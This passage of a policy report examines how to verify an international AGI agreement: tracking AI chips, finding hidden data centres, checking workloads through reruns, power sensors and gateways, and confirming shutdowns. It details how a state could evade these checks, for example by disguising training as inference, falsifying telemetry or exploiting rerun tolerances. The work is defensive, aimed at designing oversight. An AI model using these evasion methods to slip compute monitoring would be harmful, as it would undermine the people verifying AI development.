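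They recommend combining several methods. Delay-based checks would run continuously, video would provide periodic confirmation, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites and any site where something looked wrong. An AGI project would probably need more regular visits, since delay measurements cannot confirm which building the chips are in.

### American law and Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require some of these checks for exported chips. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip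 Sales to China*, 2026). The measure is not yet law, but it has a good chance because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The March committee text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to act and would accept "periodic on-site audits" instead of a technical check. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that owners could prepare for periodic visits and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The Super Micro allegations support this objection.

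The chip industry has given mixed signals about whether remote tracking is practical. Its American trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

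On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses operating data from servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers about 100,000 chips, enough to matter to an AGI project. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

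Both schemes would need changes before a group of states could rely on them. The act is meant to find chips that have gone to forbidden destinations, not to confirm a country's total. Nvidia's software leaves an American company in charge of the measurements, and some applicants would object to letting it monitor their data centres continuously. A shared inspectorate could run the landmark servers instead, though it would still depend on Nvidia for the chips' keys.

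### Home-made and older chips

A state that makes its own chips, such as China, could avoid most of these checks. No foreign seller would have a record of the chips, and the state would control their serial numbers and any secret keys. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate advanced chipmaking is ending, which would make the problem more common.

Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring the factories, so that inspectors count chips before they disperse. Counting the silicon wafers that enter a plant would not be enough, because inspectors might not know what share of the chips work. A factory that processes 1,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 large AI chips on each, produces 18,000 working chips if 30% work and 30,000 if 50% work. If the state reported the lower yield when the true yield was the higher one, it could hide 12,000 chips every month. Inspectors would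 therefore want to be present when the factory tests and packages the chips, and to see the rejects destroyed.

Factory inspections would expose valuable commercial secrets, including the yield (the share of chips that work). They would also miss chips that left the factory before the inspectors arrived, so for a state with its own chip industry, the number of chips it had at the start would remain the least reliable figure in the count.

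Older imported chips are a smaller problem, since the makers should at least have sales records. But many may lack the security features that remote checks need. Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, released in 2022, while Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its later Blackwell chips. For anything older, inspectors could count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras to show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart think all of this could begin immediately. Ansari argues that such safeguards need not withstand every attack if they reliably reveal tampering.

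Engineers could also fit a secure processor beside each existing chip to report the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one such design would take less than two years to develop and test. Someone would then have to install it in every server. If chips are near the end of their working lives, the state might find it cheaper to scrap them in front of inspectors.

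## Could a state hide a data centre large enough to matter?

If a state left chips off its first declaration and sellers' records didn't show them, inspectors would have to find the building that held them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory treat this search as one of three tasks in enforcing an AI agreement, along with preventing violations at monitored sites and making sure that new chips go only to such sites.

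Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first verification method to fail as AI gets cheaper to train. Inspectors can cut the power at a monitored site as a last resort, and they can track new chips from a handful of factories however low the compute threshold is. But hidden sites get harder to find as they get smaller, because a small site looks like an ordinary building and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

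### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Satellite images show only the outside of a building, and the cooling equipment is the most useful clue there. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents must shed about 10 megawatts, which takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual. Foreign governments can take satellite images without the state's permission. Aircraft and drones give sharper views from more angles but need access to the state's airspace, which an applicant could offer.

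Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some using as much as 500 megawatts. The records can therefore show inspectors where to look, but not what is inside. Inspectors also need the utility's cooperation, and they should probably put less trust in records from a state-owned utility.

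Procurement data includes sales records, building permits and company accounts. It is most useful for tracking chips near the factory, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations. It is less useful for tracking where the chips end up. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects as "famously secretive", and the United States has no public list of them. Outsiders would probably find even less data in a more closed country.

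Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their size by combining permits, company documents and further images. Its *Google Omaha*, for example, estimates that one site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 237 megawatts of electricity for its computers. It names Google DeepMind as the site's user, but labels this speculative.

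People who work at a site may know things that outside observers can only guess. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and could test many different claims. The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know about the site. If each worker had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87% with 200 workers and 18% with 20. The 1% is invented, and the real figure would probably be lower in a country that punishes informers harshly.

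A state might instead spread its chips over many small sites, but then more people would have to keep quiet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a training run across tens of thousands of locations. Technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain the equipment, and the state could never be sure that none of them would talk.

National intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and use sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions. Neither method seems likely to find a site without other leads. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. The sensors have to be near the building, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Agencies may have other methods that published research does not cover.

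Most of this evidence would point inspectors to suspicious addresses, which they would still have to visit. Under MIRI's proposed pause, the United States and China could order random inspections or inspections of any site that either of them suspected. If an applicant promised quick access to any address the founders named, all the other evidence would be more useful.

### How small a site can analysts find?

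Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if nobody tried to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to find. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about one megawatt, and its cooling equipment is much like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 has no distinguishing features on the outside.

They cite only one test of satellite detection. In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a classifier, a program meant to recognise data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are very little evidence, because a program that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could still work well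 below 10.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites in the sample, or say how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. This error rate could matter a great deal in a national search. In a country with a million large buildings, a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms for inspectors to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test shows detection is possible at this scale but does not establish the smallest site that analysts could find.

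All of this assumes that the owner is not hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tries to hide its sites, nobody can fully rule out ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They base this on their judgement of how well each detection method would hold up, not on a trial, and they describe the subject as under-investigated. Founders therefore have no measured detection rate to use in Bayes' rule.

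A data centre at the 10-megawatt boundary will also provide more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while its power rises only to 395 megawatts. Ten megawatts supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the site's present ratio of computing power to electricity, and would support about 23,000 at the projected ratio.

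### How many chips have no known owner?

Chip sales figures give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster.

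The totals are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI compares owners by computing power. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022. The estimates rely on company disclosures and outside analysts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of its "Other" category. So "no known owner" often means only that nobody has published the owner's name.

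Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. The large sites Epoch had identified held only 15% of the 20.2 million, although it was looking only for large, visible facilities. Epoch warns that some data centres leave no trace in news reports or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Ownership does not show who is using the chips either, because most frontier developers rent them.

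For a single applicant, the ceiling could be much lower than a million. If the inspectors' count is only 5,000 H100-equivalents below the total in sellers' records, the state cannot have a secret site of 100,000, so nobody has to search for one. This argument would help little with a state that makes its own chips or has a large smuggling trade.

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before a deal with the United States. If the world total is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the range would be about 20,000 to 280,000. The estimate is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that the United States carries out its side competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. It comes from a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for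 Plan A*, a post about the group's latest scenario. The project says its team disagreed about covert programmes and remains very uncertain.

### What a hidden site could train

Whether a hidden site matters depends on how long it would need for a prohibited run:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved)

If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and training achieves 40% of this, a site with 100,000 chips would perform 4×10^19 operations per second. A training run of 10^27 operations would then take 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The earlier estimate of four months for the same run assumed that the chips ran at peak speed.

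| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |

The table is fairly reassuring for Forethought's limit of 10^27. A site of 10,000 chips, around the size at which detection becomes unreliable, would take eight years to exceed the limit. A site of 100,000 chips could exceed it in under a year, but it would be difficult to hide, and the founders would have most of that year to find it.

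But a state may not need 10^27 operations to build a frontier model. Kaplan says most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that these figures cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and calls the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power.

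In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, and supposes a figure of 3×10^26 for one of them, Fable 5.0. If that is right, a site with 100,000 chips could train such a model in about three months, while one with 10,000 would need well over two years. But 3×10^26 is less than a third of Forethought's 10^27 limit. A state could train such a model openly and remain in good standing, so the limit would miss much of today's frontier.

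The obvious remedy is a lower limit. Anthropic has recommended since June a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for regulating large developers' models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. That threshold would trigger regulation, not a ban. If an AGI project adopted the same number as its treaty limit, a hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and one of 1,000 chips could do so in 290 days. The lower limit would cover frontier models, but the founders would have to find sites that are much harder to detect.

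A small site is even more useful to a state that already has a trained model. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, MIRI's proposed agreement separately limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. A thousand chips could exceed that in about three days. This is one reason a state's access to model weights affects how much hidden compute the founders can tolerate.

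Developers are also considering limits that do not depend on computing power. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text. Laboratories would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. This might suit declared programmes, though Kaplan sees drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A loss limit would not help with a hidden site, because nobody can measure a model without knowing that it exists.

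### How quickly the limit loses its force

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips 290 days to train today would, a year from now, take them about 48 days. The later run would use about 1.7×10^26 operations, so it would no longer break a 10^27 limit.

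The hidden site could also be smaller. After one year, about 17,000 chips could train the same model in the original 290 days. After about 15 months, 10,000 would be enough. Before the founders complete their second yearly review, the site needed could therefore shrink from a size that is difficult to hide to about the smallest that can be reliably detected.

The sixfold figure may be too high for a secret project. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A state using fewer chips might therefore gain less, though its runs could still be large enough to benefit from most of the improvements. It would also have to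 discover the new methods, steal them or learn them from published research.

The rate could also be too low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads an outside assessment of Anthropic as showing that progress there is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. If the pace of efficiency gains doubled everywhere, they would reach 36-fold in a year, and the 290 days would fall to about eight. This extrapolates from one company, and hidden projects might not improve as fast.

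How much a hidden data centre mattered to an AGI project would depend largely on how widely the project shared its research. The scenario behind Plan A, as backslashN describes it, assumes that developers can safely publish their algorithms because inspectors will be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if much smaller clusters can exploit them too. Founders might therefore withhold some training methods even from members that had passed every inspection of their declared chips.

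Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when a state enters the agreement. That seems right about the number of chips, but a hidden stock becomes more useful each year as algorithms improve, even if it never grows. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, 3,000 chips left off the first declaration could do the work of 18,000 after one year and 108,000 after two. The founders might reasonably ignore 3,000 missing chips when they admit a state, but those chips could be a serious concern by the second annual review.

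## Can inspectors tell what declared chips are being used for?

A complete list of a state's chips does not show what they are computing, so an AGI project would need workload verification, a check on what a known chip is computing or has computed. The fullest account of the options is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research institute, and four co-authors. It covers only large-scale workloads, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

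### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues would have each state declare its AI work as well as its chips. Inspectors would then have to confirm that:

- the declared work is real, so that the stated code and data did produce the stated model
- the work follows the rules, such as Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work
- the state has no hidden compute.

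A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so the overall detection rate is only about as high as that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of prohibited runs on declared chips but only 30% of hidden data centres. The detection rate d in Bayes' rule would then be about 30%, and better workload checks would not raise it.

To enforce Forethought's ban on training models to automate AI research, inspectors would also have to test the model. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as in its early stages. Before testing, inspectors would have to establish which model the chips produced, because even a good test would be useless if the state handed over a different one.

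### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible evidence into six "layers". Any one layer could in principle support every claim on the list, so using several would provide backup.

| Layer | What it measures | Who must trust what | What could leak | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data a chip runs | Inspectors must trust chips that the state owns and may have made | Little, if the chip reports only a pass or a fail | Products exist, but probably cannot withstand a state |
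| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Both sides must trust the taps and the computers that analyse the samples | Weights, code and training data | The analysis is an unsolved problem |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Both sides must trust the sensors and a secure cluster for reruns | Details of the model and how the state uses its chips | Sensors are simple, but interpreting them is hard |
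| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Staff must trust inspectors to protect them | Trade secrets | Could begin at short notice |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | The state must trust inspectors to keep to agreed questions | Trade secrets | Could begin at short notice |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages and reports from human sources | Other members must trust the agency's account | Anything the agency can collect | Already in use |

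Baker and colleagues do not put dates on any of this. They expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until substantial research, testing and construction have been done. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are somewhat more optimistic. They think governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special verification hardware.

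The layers that rely on people would be the quickest to set up. Developers credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to an early version of Google's Gemini. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, a state would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Each employee would privately read what the state had declared about their project and say whether it was true. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not identify an informant.

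Nobody knows how well this would work against a state that picks loyal staff and tells each of them very little. It will also get weaker as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know about a secret run.

### Rerunning part of a training run

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2021 under the name "proof of learning". Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to international rules in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The basic procedure has five steps:

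1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
2. Software computes a hash of each snapshot and stores it where the developer cannot change it. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the weights but would change if anyone altered them.
3. The developer later declares the code and data it used, and inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
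4. A trusted cluster loads the earlier snapshot of each pair and repeats the declared training steps.
5. The cluster compares its result with the later snapshot, and checks both snapshots against their hashes.

The trusted cluster has to satisfy both the inspectors and the state. In Baker and colleagues' design, inspectors supply and operate the machines, while the state controls the surrounding room, supervises the operators and limits what information leaves, ideally to a pass or fail result. Satisfying both is harder if the state trains on domestically made chips, because inspectors would not want to rely on chips from a supplier that might be helping the state. The developer could convert its code to run on other hardware, but the results would be harder to compare.

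Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and a tenth of them are false. If inspectors rerun 30, they have about a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. But those 30 are 3% of the training, and for a run of 10^27 operations, repeating them would take about 87 days on 10,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed.

Shorter segments would greatly reduce the computation inspectors need, because the chance of detection depends on how many segments they rerun, not on how long the segments are. If the training run were divided into 100,000 segments, rerunning 30 would take less than a day. The developer would have to keep 100,000 snapshots, each at least two terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Storing them would cost at least $9 million at the drive price that Baker and colleagues cite, $90 for two terabytes. Renting the chips for the original run would cost about $1.4 billion at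 $2 per chip-hour.

Random reruns would probably miss a false declaration that affected only a few segments. Baker and colleagues therefore add checks on every segment that need little compute, drawing on experiments that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud published in 2023. One check tests whether the model has memorised its most recent training data, as models normally do. Another requires the developer to train on the data in a verifiably random order.

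The second requirement fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, in which the model often generates its own data during training. Nobody can fix the order of that data in advance, which leaves an important gap. The published defences are also rules of thumb that worked in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues accept that new attacks could defeat them.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

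A rerun can give a slightly different answer even if the developer told the truth. Computers round the results of most calculations used in training, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant figures might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

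AI chips add very long lists of numbers, and graphics processors often run faster if they can add them in whatever order is convenient. Because of rounding, the order can slightly change the result, and different chips may also round differently. Since each training step starts from the result of the last, these small differences can grow.

Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept. If they demand an exact match, they will accuse honest developers, but a generous tolerance makes it easier for dishonest developers to cheat. In some of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration. Checking short segments should also help, because the random differences have less time to build up.

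Developers can remove much of the variation if they plan for it. Google trained its first Gemini models on deterministic equipment, which gives the same result every time. For inference, Baker and colleagues identify six causes of variation and think developers could control them all, for example by recording random choices and calculating with whole numbers.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

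A successful rerun shows that the declared training happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. For that, inspectors could compare the chips' working hours with the hours that the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak speed achieved)

Inspectors can measure total chip-hours fairly easily with tamper-evident electricity meters. It is harder to measure what share of their peak speed the chips reach, which Baker and colleagues say can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineers' skill.

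Suppose inspectors assume that training reaches 40% of peak speed, but the state's engineers have secretly reached 50%. The declared work would need only four-fifths of the time inspectors allow. On 100,000 chips over a year, the remaining fifth could perform about 3×10^26 operations, which is below Forethought's limit but enough to train a frontier model. If inspectors assumed 50% and an honest state reached only 40%, a fifth of its chip-hours would look suspicious.

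The founders could accept this margin for a small cluster but not for a very large one. Baker and colleagues likewise think that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

Network taps could narrow the margin by showing what the chips send each other, but they collect too much data to store. A tap between servers might carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and a tap between individual chips might carry about ten times as much. The taps would have to store random samples instead, and nobody has worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Tapping individual chips would also mean redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre.

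### Reading the electricity supply

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a chip's electrical activity reveals what it is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature. Its method was about 98% accurate across nine types of chip, but only 43% accurate on the hardest attempt to hide training. A more basic problem is that the readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so a state could falsify them.

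Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that software by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training 17 AI models, running them, and doing 25 kinds of non-AI work. They built a classifier to tell training, inference and other work apart. It was right 97% of the time on AI models left out of its training data.

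Training differs from inference mainly in that the chip updates the model's weights, a step inference lacks. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory and draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. To see how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they showed it three and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the other. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. But they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

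In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 while it did permitted work, then had software flag any current that differed, instead of teaching the software to recognise training. The permitted work was idling and the two stages of inference, reading a prompt and generating a reply.

The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among the declared work, usually within about three seconds. It raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Inspectors would probably have to look for patterns across many chips, which neither study tested.

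Both approaches have trouble with legitimate work that is new to them:

| Detector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier | AI models it had not seen | 97% accuracy |
| The same classifier after training on disguises | Kimpson's recordings of a chip reading prompts | Wrongly flagged all of them as training |
| Kimpson's monitor | Reading prompts, when left out of the reference recordings | Flagged all of it as undeclared |
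| A monitor based on one recording session | The same inference work on other days | Flagged 29% as undeclared |

The 97% figure therefore applies to new models doing familiar kinds of work on the same chip. It does not predict how the classifier would perform in another country's data centre. With Kimpson's method, inspectors would at least notice if they had forgotten to record a permitted task, because the alarm would keep going off.

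The more serious risk is a dishonest reference recording. If the chip was secretly training while inspectors made the recording, the monitor could later miss training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise these recordings and regularly run known training to test whether the monitor still detects it.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The cause could be a harmless software change, and even if the chip was training a model, the alarm would not show how large the run was. A state could also truthfully declare inference whose outputs are then used as training data elsewhere, and distinguishing training from inference would not catch this.

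Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's used one model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. They are good evidence that the signal exists, but they don't yet justify relying on it to police a state with 100,000 chips.

The sensors could also reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. An applicant might reasonably insist that the raw recordings never leave the site.

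### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose watching the data centre's connections to the outside world instead. A state gains little from training a secret model if it can never get the results out. Their gateway would work as follows:

1. All traffic entering or leaving the cluster passes through the gateway.
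2. The gateway standardises the timing and the technical labels of each packet of data, which could otherwise carry hidden messages.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The state keeps the original data.
4. Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the state supplies the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility checks the data against the hash and reruns the declared work to see whether it gives the same output.

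As with random checks on chips, about 3,200 would probably be enough to expose false records that made up 0.1% of the total.

The design also tries to ensure that neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. This could matter a great deal to rivals, because it is very hard to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden functions. An optical splitter gives the state a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes.

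So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design is meant for sites with 100,000 chips or more, which would need many such devices.

The gateway would not stop someone from training a model secretly inside the building or carrying out a storage drive. Inspectors would still have to monitor the site physically, and somebody would have to build the secure facility. Like proof of training, the method depends on reruns that match the original computation closely enough to expose a false record.

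### Guarantees built into the hardware

Chips could also provide evidence of their own use. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it has approved system software. A related feature, confidential computing, lets several parties combine secret data by encrypting it and releasing it only to a program they have all approved. The hardware then runs the program without showing anyone the data and signs the result. An inspector could test a state's model this way without the inspector seeing the weights or the state seeing the test.

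Some of this technology already exists. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Open-source software can also issue a limited certificate of how a model was made.

But commercial security features have a poor record against skilled attackers. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related technology from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers also cannot easily fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

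Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would pair an AI chip with a separate security processor, the kind of add-on that could also report the chip's location. Both would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would see all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip, so it could count operations, save snapshots and control which other chips the AI chip worked with. In stricter versions, it could stop the chip when a run reached an agreed limit, though a state might fear that others would use this power for sabotage.

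When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, securely counting operations on the chip still required basic research and had no working prototypes. Nobody had published a figure for how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip down. Ansari cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the version that engineers could add to existing chips. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms generally.

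Cryptography could in theory make trusted hardware unnecessary. But Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving in zero knowledge that a 13-billion-parameter model had produced a given output took about 500,000 times as much computation as running the model.

A cruder option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but they could not efficiently share the much larger amounts of data that training produces. Inspectors would check the cables and would not need to see the code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, which makes it one of the more practical ideas for a state that mainly wants to run models.

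### Switching the chips off

Any of these methods could produce an alarm that nobody can explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in stages, first asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious site more closely, then requesting more intrusive access. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared chips while they investigate.

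Inspectors could verify a shutdown with equipment they already have. They would count the chips, watch staff disconnect the power, then seal the racks and leave cameras and electricity meters behind. They would also have to look for hidden cables and generators. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses about 140 megawatts, so it is obvious whether it is on or off. Inspectors would not have to work out what the chips are computing, and the state would not have to reveal its code, data or models.

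The drawback is that idling chips is expensive. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rental price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, idling 100,000 H100s would forgo about $4.8 million a day, or $1.75 billion a year. The state would also lose the work its companies, hospitals and laboratories were doing on them. An honest state would suffer the same losses after a false alarm, so founders might have to offer compensation.

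Inspectors also cannot learn from a shutdown what the chips did before, and switching chips off does not affect hidden compute or copies of a finished model. But a shutdown need not cover every chip. If a state with 100,000 chips switched off 90,000, the remaining 10,000 would need about eight years to perform 10^27 operations. Inspectors would know that these chips could not reach that total sooner, even without knowing what they were computing. Under a lower limit, the state would have to switch off more chips or accept closer checks on those still running.

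## How could a state prove that it has closed its frontier AI programme?

A state could switch off its chips in front of inspectors and resume training within weeks, because it would still have its engineers, code and model weights. Forethought wants non-members to promise to stop frontier training, and that promise would therefore have to cover more than chips.

A state's frontier AI programme can reasonably be considered closed if nobody under the state's jurisdiction is training frontier models or doing the research needed for new ones, and if what remains of the programme would not allow a quick restart. The state could keep using its existing models. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the development of more capable AI but let people keep using current systems.

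| Part of the programme | Evidence that it has ended | What could survive unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Idle or monitored chips, electricity records | A run on undeclared or rented chips |
| Staff | Payrolls, tax records, new employers, interviews | A small team with other job titles |
| Research | Closed projects, code reviews, interviews | Experiments on a handful of chips |
| Model weights | Supervised destruction of the declared copies | Any other copy |
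| Code | Sealed archives and logs of who opened them | Private copies, and what engineers remember |
| Data | Sealed datasets, cancelled contracts with suppliers | Private copies, or new data that a model generates |
| State funding of private laboratories | Budgets, loans, contracts, share registers | Support disguised as cheap power, land or military orders |

The founders of an AGI project may not need to trace state funding, which is easy to disguise. MIRI's draft makes each state responsible for preventing prohibited research anywhere in its jurisdiction, and also bars it from funding, hosting or supervising such research. Inspectors would then only have to show that the work took place, whoever paid for it. The project could adopt the same rule, though an applicant would first need laws that bind its private companies.

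### Deleting the weights

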